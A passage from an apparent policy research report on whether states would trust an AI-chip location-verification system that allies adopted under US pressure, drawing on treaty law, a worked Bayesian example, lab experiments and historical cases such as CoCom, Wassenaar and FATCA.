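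Farrell and Newman stress that an established hub is hard to leave because its users have to agree on an alternative and move together. A treaty that began with the American system as a stopgap could still be using it years later. The hub would lose power if many more firms sold advanced chips, since the argument does not apply to goods with many suppliers. But chips from those new suppliers might carry no mechanism, so a weaker hub could also mean worse coverage.

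### When power chooses the standard

The optimistic case begins with states that all want a common rule but disagree about which one. *Global Communications and National Power* (Krasner, 1991) describes them as choosing among points on the Pareto frontier, the outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The blog post *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle* (Farrell, 2024) uses a game of this kind to explain political scientist Jack Knight's argument that power matters more to how social rules emerge than most economists think.

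In a numerical example, the United States and Brazil both want a common way to count chips. An American-run system gives the United States a benefit of 3 and Brazil 1, while a jointly run system gives the United States 1 and Brazil 3. If they fail to agree, both get 0. If the United States builds its system first and refuses to consider another, Brazil can join and get 1 or stay out and get 0. It joins and benefits, but less than it would have under a joint system.

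Krasner found that national power decided such outcomes in communications. States formed international arrangements for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the matter alone, and the rules changed as power shifted. They formed none for radio broadcasting or remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), where power was lopsided and governments disagreed on basic principles.

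Export enforcement with chips looks more like remote sensing, because the United States can require location checks on its own exports whether or not Brazil approves. A treaty would be different, because the United States can't attach a mechanism to a chip that China designed and made. It would need Chinese cooperation, and China could ask for a different operator for the system in return. American power could therefore explain how the system spread among buyers and still not be enough to make it the treaty's system.

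The game also omits the harm that a verification standard can do to the states that use it. Two countries that adopt the same plug gain from it no matter who designed it. But a verification standard leads to accusations against its users, and a party that joined for a benefit of 1 may lose far more than that from the operator's findings. Buchanan and Keohane make a related distinction between international institutions and the rule of the road, which raises no question of legitimacy because drivers are unlikely to care which side they use as long as everyone uses the same one.

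Beth Simmons's 2001 article on the harmonization of capital market rules helps to identify when other states would want to copy a powerful one. She asked whether foreign regulators had their own incentive to follow the dominant financial centre, and whether that centre suffered if they didn't. Where they had little incentive and their laxity harmed the centre, as with money laundering, she expected political pressure. Location checks probably fit this case. Smuggling through Malaysia hurts American policy much more than it hurts Malaysia, and a Malaysian data centre gains nothing obvious from being tracked. If Washington offered faster licences or larger quotas for chips with location mechanisms, buyers would have more incentive to accept them and might become attached to the system. But they would value it for the chips it got them, which would not require much confidence in its findings.

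### Joining because staying out has become worse

Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) is about states that willingly join an arrangement and still lose by it. Gruber argues that a group of powerful states can go ahead without the others and so eliminate the status quo the others preferred. One of his cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. Once Canada and the United States had their own trade agreement, Mexico could no longer keep the old status quo, in which neither country had privileged access to the other's market.

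Suppose the Dutch government would most like to keep setting its own export limits, as it does now. Its second choice is to match the American limits and keep a Dutch licensing office, and its last is to refuse and have the Commerce Department apply American law to ASML directly. The MATCH Act would remove the first option, and the Dutch would then choose the second. That choice would be rational, but it would not show whether they approved of the policy.

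Hurd's categories overlap here. He treats an actor as coerced when it ends up worse off than before, and as self-interested when it ends up better off than under any other available option, even if someone else has narrowed those options. The Dutch government would meet both descriptions. The MATCH Act would also go further than Gruber's mechanism requires, because its sponsors present the penalty as leverage. Chip security is more likely to follow the route Gruber describes, without a threat. Nvidia could ship every data-centre chip with location software, and a government that wanted chips without it would have nowhere to buy them.

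Members who join on these terms have a reason to stay only while exclusion hurts them, so a treaty that relied on them would be vulnerable to changes in the chip market. If Chinese companies began selling comparable chips with no American mechanism, refusing would hurt buyers such as Malaysia less, and a location system that seemed well established could lose much of its membership within a few purchasing cycles. Shared control could give members another reason to stay, as could direct benefits, such as location records that helped Malaysian police recover stolen servers.

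### What treaty law does about pressure

Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) makes a treaty void if a state procured it by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter, but it does not cover economic or political pressure. At the conference that drafted the convention, a group of developing states wanted to include both. Western governments objected that the idea was too vague and would put too many existing treaties in doubt. The conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion in the making of treaties, but the declaration does not make treaties obtained this way void.

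If the United States threatened Brazil with tariffs until it signed an AI treaty, the treaty would therefore almost certainly be valid. Article 52 applies even less to the allied chip security rules, because they are domestic laws, and a law is still validly enacted if a parliament passes it to avoid a foreign penalty. The Dutch would need a different legal basis for objecting to the MATCH Act.

The Vienna Convention does protect third states in one way, because under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. An agreement between the United States and its allies to share location data could not oblige Brazil to answer accusations based on that data. Brazil would take on that duty only by joining a treaty that included it, and it would have the most bargaining power over the operator and the data at that point.

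### The dispute over American jurisdiction

The legality of the foreign direct product rule is seriously disputed. A state normally makes law for its own territory and nationals, but international law's protective principle also lets it regulate certain conduct by foreigners abroad that is directed against its security. The United States relies on this principle, and its trade agreements generally contain exceptions for national security.

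Critics accept that a narrow rule on military goods fits the principle, but they object to newer versions that cover almost anything sold to a blacklisted company, including consumer goods that no American agency has identified as dangerous. They also point to a rule extending the blacklist to firms at least half owned by listed companies. The United States suspended that rule for a year in exchange for China halting its curbs on rare earth exports. The critics argue that the United States would not have bargained over a measure that was truly necessary for security.

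That inference is weaker than it looks, because governments often trade away security measures, and arms control largely consists of such trades. The objection about ordinary goods is stronger, but it has less force against AI chips, because the United States lists them by performance and consistently explains why they matter militarily. International tribunals also tend to defer to governments on such questions. In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that members generally define their own essential security interests, although they must do so in good faith.

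The Chip Security Act also raises the problem of enforcement abroad, which is legally distinct from making rules about conduct abroad. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without a rule permitting it. An on-site audit in Malaysia by American officials would be enforcement there and would need Malaysia's permission. It is hard to say whether a ping from a server in Virginia to a chip in Malaysia would also count as enforcement there.

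No court is likely to settle this soon. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during Nicaragua's case against it. It has also blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, so a government that loses before a panel can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body with no members. The objection would probably still be unresolved when negotiators considered using the American system for a treaty.

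If allies passed their own chip security rules, much of the jurisdiction problem would disappear, because a Dutch or Taiwanese law regulating exporters in the country's own territory is ordinary territorial law. American pressure would thus strengthen the system's legal basis, but through consent obtained in a way that Buchanan and Keohane would discount.

### Lawful rules and believable reports

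A rule can be legal without being legitimate in other senses. Thomas (2013) distinguishes legal, moral and social legitimacy, and argues that confusion arises when people blur what is being judged, who is judging it and on what basis. An allied chip rule could be lawful in every respect while officials in Brasília regarded it as an American instrument. They might also accept the ally's right to pass it but doubt the resulting reports.

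Conversely, governments routinely believe intelligence that someone obtained illegally. If a spy brought Brazil convincing documents about a hidden data centre, Brazil would act on them without asking whether the spy had the right to take them. But it would probably refuse to give the spy's employer the authority to judge Brazilian data centres.

Consent, Article 52 and jurisdiction therefore mainly concern whether the allied government had the right to adopt the rule, or the United States to press for it. Whether a third state should believe a report that a chip has moved depends on how good the sensor is and how honest the operator is, and a simple calculation shows how the two interact.

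### How much a report should change a third state's mind

Suppose Brazil is judging an accusation that another treaty party has moved chips in violation of the treaty. Before any report from the location system, Brazil thinks there is a 20% chance that the party has done so. The system detects 90% of real violations and wrongly reports 5% of compliant parties. All figures in this example are invented to show the reasoning.

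In 1,000 such cases, there would be 200 violations and 800 cases of compliance. The system would report 180 of the violations and 40 of the cases of compliance. Of these 220 reports, 180 would be correct, so a report should raise Brazil's belief in a violation from 20% to about 82%.

Now suppose Brazil thinks there is a 30% chance that the operator has decided to accuse this party regardless of the facts. In 300 of the 1,000 cases, the operator accuses everyone, including 60 violators and 240 compliant parties. In the other 700, it reports honestly, and the system flags 126 violators and 28 compliant parties. Of the 454 accusations, 186 are correct. The same report now raises Brazil's belief that the party is a violator to only about 41%, so Brazil should still think the accusation is more likely false than true.

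Better sensors do little to fix this. The last column of the table is for a system that catches every violation and never raises a false alarm.

| Chance that the operator would accuse regardless | Belief after a report, original sensor | Belief after a report, perfect sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 100% |
| 5% | 70% | 83% |
| 10% | 61% | 71% |
| 20% | 49% | 56% |
| 30% | 41% | 45% |

If Brazil thinks there is a 30% chance that an accusation is rigged, a perfect sensor raises its confidence in the accusation by about four percentage points. Halving that chance raises its confidence by more, and eliminating it doubles it. If Brazil wanted to be 75% sure before joining sanctions, the chance of a rigged accusation would have to fall below about 3% with the original sensor.

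An operator might also hide its friends' violations. Say Brazil thinks there is a 20% chance that one of those friends has committed a violation. If the operator is honest, the absence of a report should lower that estimate to under 3%. If Brazil thinks there is a 30% chance that the operator would suppress any finding against that party, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. China would have this concern if the US Commerce Department reported on data centres in Virginia.

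The calculation treats the operator's bias as a fixed chance, which is too crude. The United States would presumably be more tempted to accuse China falsely than Brazil, and a government that fabricated a report would risk its credibility if it were exposed. Real governments also don't update their beliefs so neatly, and they may reject a report in public while believing it in private, especially when accepting it would concede the operator's authority over them. The calculation is most useful to the other states that would have to decide whether to respond, since the accused government generally knows whether it moved the chips.

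### What would lower the 30%

The most direct remedy is to transfer operation of the system to a body with staff from several parties. If that body held the keys and issued the findings, American officials could no longer make an accusation on their own. The transfer would have to include the processing of location data, because a multinational secretariat that received already processed results from an American company would still rely on that company. This remedy does not depend on how an ally came to pass its law, provided that the law allows the transfer.

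Open data would make fabrication harder. If the operator had to give the parties the raw timing records behind each report, their own engineers could recompute the distances and spot an unfounded accusation. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, so the buyer assumes the worst, often correctly. Under their standard, outsiders should also be able to use the information to contest the terms on which the institution is held accountable. Data centres would resist full publication, for commercial and security reasons, so the records might go only to the parties' inspectors. The records would also be useless if the operator could forge a chip's replies.

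Reciprocity works less directly. Extending the checks to American data centres would not stop an American operator from lying about Brazil, but other states could test the operator by comparing its reports on American sites with what they already knew from satellite images or company accounts. It could also make a false accusation riskier if another state ran the checks on American chips and could retaliate in kind. Reciprocity would do more for the question of right, since Brazil could no longer complain that only foreigners were inspected.

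The history of adoption matters more when allies act as additional witnesses. Suppose the American operator reports a violation to Brazil, and an ally that checks the same chips with its own equipment reports the same. If Brazil considers the two operators independent, and gives each a 30% chance of accusing regardless of the facts, the two reports should raise its belief that a violation occurred to about 66%. If Brazil instead thinks the ally would repeat any accusation Washington had decided on, they raise its belief only to about 42%, one point more than the American report did alone. A record of yielding to American threats is evidence that the ally would repeat Washington's accusations.

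How an ally adopted a rule is inconclusive evidence of its independence, and it might mislead. A government that publicly fought the American demand for a year and then gave in may look more independent than one that copied the American rule at once because it agreed. Brazil would learn more from the ally's later conduct, such as whether it ever contradicted the United States over a particular shipment.

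The effects of the original pressure could also remain in the rule's text. An ally that copied an American rule to obtain certification might have copied clauses that require data to be sent to the Commerce Department, or that let American officials decide when to strengthen the mechanisms. Negotiators could remove such clauses, but each removal would need a new parliamentary vote and might put the ally's certification at risk.

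Third states might still treat the pressure as a sign of American character, reasoning that a government that threatened its friends to get the system might also be willing to abuse it. Brazil should give this inference some weight, though probably not much, because it already has better evidence of American conduct. In 2018, as Farrell and Newman recount, the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran that penalised foreign firms, including some with no American presence, and France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

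## Experiments and surveys on imposed and agreed rules

Theory doesn't settle whether people treat a rule differently after it has been adopted under pressure. A laboratory experiment can test this directly by giving two groups the same rule and letting only one of them choose it. Real cases are harder to compare because governments that accept a rule freely usually differ in other ways from those that accept it under pressure.

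### A fine that players chose or a computer imposed

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, ran such an experiment with 276 students at Brown University. The students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in anonymous groups of four. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A computer formed new pairs within each group after every round.

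Each group then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected while their partner cooperated. The payoffs, in points worth two cents each, were as follows.

| Player's own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, no fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

With the fine, cooperating pays slightly more than defecting if the partner cooperates, but much less if the partner defects. A player who cares only about money should cooperate only when at least 94% sure that the partner will cooperate too, so the fine works well only among players who trust each other almost completely.

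After the vote, the computer decided at random whether to count the votes. If it ignored them, it also decided at random whether to impose the fine. The players learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes had decided this, but not the vote count. Then they played ten more rounds.

In the first of these rounds, 72% of players cooperated in groups that had voted for the fine, compared with 50% in groups where the computer had imposed it. That gap overstates the effect of choosing the fine. Groups that voted for it contained more people who wanted it (55 of 72 players, compared with 33 of 64), and those people might cooperate more under any fine. Everyone had voted before learning what the computer would do, so Dal Bó and colleagues could compare players who had voted the same way. Among those who had voted for the fine, 82% cooperated when the vote brought it in and 58% when the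 computer did. Among those who had voted against it, the figures were 41% and 42%.

Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted it down. The authors estimate that about 4 of those points came from differences in who was in each group, 36 from the fine itself and 14 from having chosen it. Choosing the rule therefore raised cooperation, but by less than half as much as the rule itself.

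A successful vote might also increase cooperation because players learn that others in the group want to cooperate, rather than because they respect a rule they chose. To check, the researchers ran extra sessions with 148 new students. Some groups learned from the computer that at least two members had voted for the fine, which was then imposed regardless of the vote. Supporters of the fine in those groups cooperated 62.5% of the time, still well below 82%. The researchers attribute about a fifth of the effect to information.

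When the researchers looked only at groups whose votes had tied, the difference shrank to 52% against 44%, with too few groups to tell whether it was real. The experiment also differs from US pressure on allies because a computer imposed the fine at random, whereas the United States has interests of its own. An ally might resent that pressure more than a student resents a random fine, or less if it thought the Americans had good reasons.

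With those cautions, the Dutch government resembles the supporters whose votes the computer ignored more than it resembles the opponents. The Netherlands had already adopted its own equipment controls and objected to having more imposed on it. If governments behaved like the students, an ally that broadly agreed with chip security rules could become less cooperative when Washington forced them on it, while an ally that had never wanted the rules would be slow to cooperate either way.

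### Mild and severe penalties

Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, tested whether the size of the penalty changes how people respond to imposed and agreed rules. They put 102 students at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland into groups of three and gave each student 20 points. Every point a student contributed to a common pot returned half a point to each group member. If all three contributed everything, each would end up with 30 points, but a student could gain by keeping points while the others contributed.

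The "law" in this game required students to contribute all 20 of their points. A student who does so loses 10 points net, so a fine of 14 points should deter a selfish player from holding back, but a fine of 4 should not. Some students played under fines imposed by the experimenters, while others decided on each fine by majority vote.

The severe fine worked whether the experimenters imposed it or the group voted for it, with average payments of 93% and 96% of the maximum, respectively. With the mild fine, payments averaged 38% when the experimenters imposed it, barely above the 30% that students paid with no law, but 64% when the group voted for it. The published version, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (2006), reaches the same conclusion.

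Swiss students who voted against the mild fine still contributed 68% once it had passed, about as much as supporters, whereas opponents at Brown were no more cooperative in the first round after a vote than after an imposed fine. Tyran and Feld think students read a yes vote as a promise. Students expected the other two members to contribute about 25% if neither had voted for the law and about 95% if both had. Such information mattered much less in the Brown sessions, but the Swiss students made a separate decision for each possible number of yes votes, which probably drew their attention to the votes. The Swiss comparison between voted and imposed fines is also less reliable, because the students under imposed fines never voted and the researchers could not match them with voters who had the same preference.

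If governments responded in the same way, the origin of a chip security rule would matter little while the United States enforced it with heavy penalties. An allied exporter at risk of losing access to American technology would keep its location records whether or not its parliament had wanted the law. A treaty body would usually have weaker penalties, perhaps only a critical report, so the mild fine is the better comparison for it. The way the ally adopted the rule could then start to affect how carefully its exporters kept their records, at the point when other states began to rely on them.

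### Where the effect failed to appear

Vollan, Landmann and colleagues (2013), in *Cooperation and Authoritarian Values*, repeated the Swiss design in China, using only a mild fine, with 150 students from a Beijing university and 149 workers from a company in Hubei. Average payments were 60% under the imposed law and 59% in groups that had voted for the same law. Chinese participants paid much more than the Swiss students under the imposed law and slightly less under the chosen one, so the advantage of voting disappeared.

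Voting looked even worse when the researchers counted every group that voted, including the 63% that rejected the law. Payments then averaged 50%, ten points lower than under the imposed law, and supporters of the law who lost the vote cut their payments sharply. A fair comparison between voting and imposition has to include the groups that refused. Negotiated harmonization has the same drawback, because it also allows refusals. If Washington asked its allies to adopt location checks and let them decline, some would, and the treaty would start with gaps in its coverage.

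The participants also filled in a questionnaire about their values. Among both workers and students, those who put more weight on obeying authority paid more under the imposed law relative to the voted one. Among participants who scored below average on obedience, payments under the imposed law and in the voting groups did not differ significantly. These results don't show that Chinese officials would mind imposed rules less than European officials would. The authority in this experiment was a Chinese research team in a Chinese classroom or factory, so respect for it is little evidence of how Beijing would treat an American rule. The summons to Nvidia over the H20 is more relevant evidence.

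Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2024), in *The democracy effect*, developed a simpler way to separate the effect of democratic choice from the effect of the mix of voters. The original result held when they applied this method to the Brown data. But they found no benefit from democratic choice in a new experiment, where participants did a task that took real effort and one person's pay did not depend on how hard anyone else worked.

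Choosing a rule together may mainly help people who depend on each other's cooperation, which would explain the null result, though the result doesn't prove it. Keeping a record of exported chips is partly a solitary task, which an ally can do well or badly whatever others do. Staying within a treaty limit on chips is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because each party's restraint is worth more to it if the others show restraint too. The origin of a rule might therefore affect whether states keep an AI agreement more than how well they keep records.

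### Surveys on international bodies

Survey experiments come closer to the third state's position because they ask people to judge an institution that others run. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in autumn 2016. Some respondents read one short favourable statement about an international body, for instance that the United Nations holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, then rated their confidence in the body from 0 to 10. A control group rated the body without reading a statement. The experiment covered the UN's work on security, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

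Averaged over the three subjects, every kind of statement raised confidence.

| Quality that the statement described | Rise in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

These changes are small on an 11-point scale, although 0.53 is about the size of the gap between the control group's confidence in the UN on security and its confidence in the IMF. Respondents cared about both how a body works and what it achieves, and neither clearly mattered more. A chip location system with an unattractive history might therefore win some confidence by working well.

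Equal say had the smallest effect, which counts somewhat against the view that third states mainly want a vote. Dellmuth and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by the political scientist Tana Johnson, who found that international bodies are seen as less legitimate when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. The two results may be compatible, because people generally react more strongly to bad news about an institution than to good news, and the 2019 survey used only good news. A statement that one country runs the system and can overrule the rest might have lowered confidence more than equal say raised it.

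On security, only the statements about open decisions and about democracy had statistically significant effects. On climate, none did, and for the IMF, every statement except the one about equal say did. Each topic had fewer respondents than the combined sample, so some effects may have been too small to detect. The researchers suggest that people may hold more powerful bodies to stricter standards, noting that the IMF has far-reaching authority while the UN climate convention has very little. People may also respond more to news about bodies they know less well. Under either explanation, the public would judge a new AI verification body on many of its qualities, because it would be unfamiliar and able to accuse governments.

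The statements described how the body works now, not how it came about, so the survey can't show whether people would object to a well-run institution because it began through coercion. The survey is also ten years old and predates the recent American pressure on allies. Polls on trust in American technology would be more recent, but they wouldn't answer this question either. Someone in Malaysia might happily buy an American phone, distrust the Commerce Department and have no view on how the Dutch came to adopt an export rule.

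### From students to states

In all the laboratory games, the players lived under the rule they obeyed or broke. A third state such as Brazil would be watching an ally apply a rule that Washington had pressed on it, and deciding whether to believe the results. No player had that role. The experiments therefore give no direct evidence that a third state would distrust an imposed rule, and a treaty negotiator can't use the percentages from Brown or St. Gallen to estimate how much trust to expect.

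They do support a less direct way that pressure could lead to distrust, which is that reluctant allies would keep poor records, as Hurd would expect. If halfhearted enforcement cut the honest system's catch rate from 90% to 60% in the earlier calculation for Brazil, an accusation would still raise Brazil's belief in a violation to 75%, compared with 82% before. But when the system reported nothing, Brazil would still see a nearly 10% chance of a violation, instead of under 3%. Careless allies would mainly weaken the system's ability to reassure, which is most of what treaty verification does from day to day.

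Governments can also investigate for themselves. The Swiss students had to guess what the other two would do, and most survey respondents knew little about the organisations they rated, so one sentence could change their ratings. A government can ask its intelligence service whether an ally's customs officers really inspect shipments, and its engineers can take a chip apart. The more a state can check, the less it has to infer from how a rule began. This would help China more than Malaysia, which may have few independent sources on data centres abroad and therefore more reason to judge a system by its reputation.

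Other differences between the experiments and a treaty could have effects in either direction. Tyran and Feld's students played once and anonymously, so they had no reputations to protect, whereas governments deal with each other for decades. Dal Bó and colleagues think their findings apply best to small settings such as villages and firms, and say it is unclear how far they apply to states. Yet a treaty among the few countries that make or buy most advanced chips would also have few members. Each member government would have ministries that disagree, and a minister who resented American pressure might give the work to an official who did not know about the pressure.

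Public opinion matters even where officials have better information, because a parliament may have to ratify the treaty, and opponents could campaign on the claim that it relies on a system the United States forced on its allies. The survey findings on openness would apply best to that debate, since voters would know about as little as the respondents did.

### Testing officials

A laboratory could fill part of the gap cheaply by adding an outsider to the game. A group of students would adopt a duty to report its own violations, either freely or because a richer player threatened to take its points. The outsider would see which had happened and then decide how much to stake on the group's reports. This would show whether people trust reports less when the group accepted the duty under threat, and whether they are right to. It would also include a real threat from another player, unlike the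 earlier experiments, in which a computer or an experimenter imposed the fines.

A better test of the treaty question would recruit officials who handle export control, arms control or cybersecurity in countries such as Brazil, India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Each would read one of eight randomly assigned descriptions of the same location system, with the same error rates. The descriptions would differ in whether allies had adopted the system to escape an American penalty or after open negotiation, whether the Commerce Department or a joint body ran it, and whether it covered chips in the United States. Officials would then estimate the chance that a reported violation was real, and say separately whether they would advise their government to accept the system's findings about their country's data centres. Asking both questions would help show whether an official doubted the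 readings or the operator's right to judge.

Finding enough officials would be difficult. Assuming their answers on a 0 to 10 scale had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a study would need roughly 800 officials to detect an effect of half a point, about the largest in the 2019 survey, and about 90 to detect an effect of 1.5 points. A study of realistic size could detect only large effects, but a small effect would be unlikely to change whether a government joined a treaty. Asking each official to judge several versions would reduce the number needed.

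The most useful result would be how the rules' origin and their operator together affect officials' ratings. If officials rated the coerced version lower only when the Commerce Department ran it, negotiators could fix most of the problem by handing the system to a joint body. If officials also rated it lower under a joint body, the treaty might need new rules written by its parties.

Officials might also answer strategically, since a survey that showed Brazil willing to accept American data would weaken its bargaining position. Keeping answers anonymous or surveying recently retired officials would reduce this problem. Chinese officials would be the most important to hear from but the hardest to recruit, and Beijing might well refuse to let them take part.

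## Historical cases in which pressure came first

Governments have sometimes had to decide whether to rely on a system that began as another state's demand, a decision that no laboratory has studied. Western export controls, the exchange of bank records between tax authorities, nuclear safeguards and the disarmament of Iraq all started with one state or a small group pressing others. In each case a different arrangement later replaced the first or developed alongside it. These cases show which states came to rely on the newer arrangement, and how the operator, data, membership and checks on the rule makers had changed by then.

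### CoCom and the threat to cut off aid

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as an informal "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Officials met in Paris to agree lists of restricted goods, and each member enforced them under its own law. By the time it ended, CoCom had 17 members, made up of every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia (Congressional Research Service, *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, 2006).

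The U.S. Congress's *Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act* (October 1951) tied American aid to an embargo on the Soviet bloc. An American official listed the goods to embargo, and any country that knowingly let them reach the bloc more than 60 days after they were listed would lose all American military, economic and financial aid. The president could continue the aid if ending it would clearly harm US security, but not for a country that shipped arms or atomic materials. He had to explain each exception to Congress and review it every quarter. Aid recipients also had to give Washington enough information to judge whether they were cooperating. The House passed the bill unanimously and the Senate by 55 votes to 16, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

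The MATCH Act also has a deadline, a waiver and continued monitoring of allies. The 1951 threat was serious because much of Western Europe still depended on American aid. But presidents used the exception, and historians generally agree that no major ally lost its aid. Lind and Mastanduno write that from the later 1950s Washington mostly deferred to its partners' wish for a shorter list.

The allies stayed in CoCom for more than four decades but enforced its rules unevenly. The Congressional Research Service notes that France, Britain and West Germany often seemed more concerned with helping their exporters. In 1987 American analysts traced unusually quiet Soviet submarine propellers to milling machines that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold in breach of the rules. Such lapses would be expected under Hurd's argument about rules that rest on fear. But the Toshiba case is ambiguous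 evidence for that argument, because a company can also deceive a government that means to comply.

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

On 30 December 1981, after Poland's government declared martial law, the United States widened its restrictions on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union. The Soviets were building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European companies held contracts for it. On 18 June, Reagan's *Statement on the Extension of United States Sanctions* (1982) extended the restrictions to equipment made by American companies' foreign subsidiaries and by foreign companies under American licences.

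Washington had laid the legal groundwork in the early 1950s, when foreign buyers and licensees of American technology began having to sign a clause promising to follow US regulations when they resold it or its products (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The European Community (1982) objected in a formal legal protest on 12 August, arguing that a government that systematically encourages such clauses is using private contracts to get around the limits international law sets on its jurisdiction. Nvidia's location requirement for some cloud providers is also a contract term, so a government could make a similar complaint if it thought Washington had encouraged the requirement.

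The Community also argued that goods and technology have no nationality, and that under the ban European firms were "pressed into service" for American trade policy. In its view, the United States could not justify the ban on national security grounds because it had issued the ban as a foreign policy measure.

European governments did more than make legal protests. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, an American company, to ship its compressors for the pipeline, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982), which criticized the order. Britain issued a statement and order (1982) under a 1980 law meant to protect its trade from foreign interference.

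Minutes of a National Security Council (1982) meeting on 9 November record how Reagan's advisers planned to end the dispute. Secretary of State George Shultz said the talks had found common ground, which let the allies feel they had not been negotiating "under duress", and that their final approval depended on changes to the sanctions. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger thought there would have been no movement without the pain the sanctions had caused. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige favoured lifting them soon, because companies would find ways around them within a couple of years. Shultz suggested saying the United States was acting "in the light of this agreement", which avoided presenting the agreement and the change in sanctions as a trade.

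Four days later Reagan lifted the sanctions. In his radio address, he called the agreement "a victory for all the allies" (Reagan Library 1982). The allies had promised not to sign new contracts for Soviet gas during a joint study of alternatives, and to strengthen existing controls on strategic goods. According to Weinberger, French officials were already saying privately that the paper contained nothing new.

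Someone who read only the address would probably class the agreement as negotiated. The minutes suggest that the allies bargained over the text under threat of a penalty, and that both sides preferred not to say so. A Brazilian official judging an allied chip rule would have the public announcement but might wait decades for the minutes of the talks.

### Russia and the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's members decided in November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history, they kept using CoCom's lists under national law while they negotiated a successor. The lists had targeted the Soviet Union, but Russia wanted to join the new body. The United States refused to admit Russia while it was selling weapons to Iran, but other members did not want to start without it. In June 1995 Russia promised to make no new arms contracts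 with Iran, and in September it entered the talks. The Wassenaar Arrangement had 33 founding members in July 1996 and now has 42.

CoCom worked by consensus, which in practice let any member, usually the United States, veto another's export of a listed item. But the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996) leaves each export decision to the state concerned. If one member refuses a licence for sensitive goods and another approves an essentially identical sale within three years, the second member's only obligation is to notify the others within 60 days. The text names no target, and members exchange information in confidence.

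Russia accepted lists derived from CoCom's, though with reservations. A footnote to Wassenaar's founding text records that Russia, France and Ukraine regard the dual-use list, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, as a reference list. No inspector checks whether members report their exports truthfully. In 1999 the United States proposed more detailed reporting and a ban on making sales that another member had refused, but Russia and Ukraine reportedly blocked both. Wassenaar is good evidence that a former target can adopt a rival's technical standard, but it offers little evidence about whether the target would believe the rival's accusations.

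The Wassenaar Arrangement also shows a problem with letting any member block changes to the control lists. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) cites reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, found that a growing number of states, and the EU, had responded by adopting the blocked controls outside the arrangement. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reports that in November the EU added further data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment in this way. Lind and Mastanduno write that Russia has also used the arrangement's information sharing to gather intelligence. An AI treaty would run the same risk if it shared raw location records with every party to guard against American control. It would also need a way to update its list of chips without unanimity.

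China has not joined the Wassenaar Arrangement. American officials said in the 1990s that they had not invited it because it exported weapons to Iran and Pakistan and did not meet other membership criteria. Its absence therefore does not show whether Wassenaar's terms would have satisfied it, and China is the state that matters most to an AI treaty.

### FATCA and the Common Reporting Standard

In March 2010, after scandals over Swiss banks that had helped Americans hide money, Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). It requires foreign banks to find accounts belonging to US taxpayers and report them to the Internal Revenue Service. Since July 2014, if a bank refuses, payers have had to withhold 30% tax from certain US payments to it, such as dividends and interest. Few international banks could do without American securities, so most had little choice but to comply.

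Many banks could not comply without breaking privacy laws at home. In February 2012 France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain announced a way around this with the United States, and Britain signed the first bilateral agreement that September. Under the most common model, banks report to their own government, which passes the data on to Washington. More than 100 governments have reached agreements with the United States. Some receive data in return on income their residents earn in America, but not on the residents' account balances. In the agreements, the United States acknowledged that the exchange should become equal and promised to support the necessary legislation, which Congress has not passed.

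In April 2013 the same five European governments announced a plan to exchange bank data among themselves, modeled on the American FATCA system. The G20 took up the idea, and in 2014 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, published the Common Reporting Standard, which it openly based on the bilateral FATCA agreements. In October 2014, 51 jurisdictions signed the agreement to apply the standard, and the first exchanges took place in September 2017. More than 100 jurisdictions now take part, but the United States does not.

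Under the OECD standard, each tax authority sends records directly to the partners it has accepted, so no single government collects everyone's data. Other members review whether each authority keeps the records confidential. French banks report on their Chinese clients, and Chinese banks on their French ones. China agreed to the substance of a FATCA agreement with Washington in 2014 but had still not signed it years later. It joined the OECD standard in December 2015 and began exchanging data in 2018. Both systems require similar information from banks, and China faced them at about the same time, so timing is unlikely to explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that the OECD standard gave China records of its own residents' accounts abroad.

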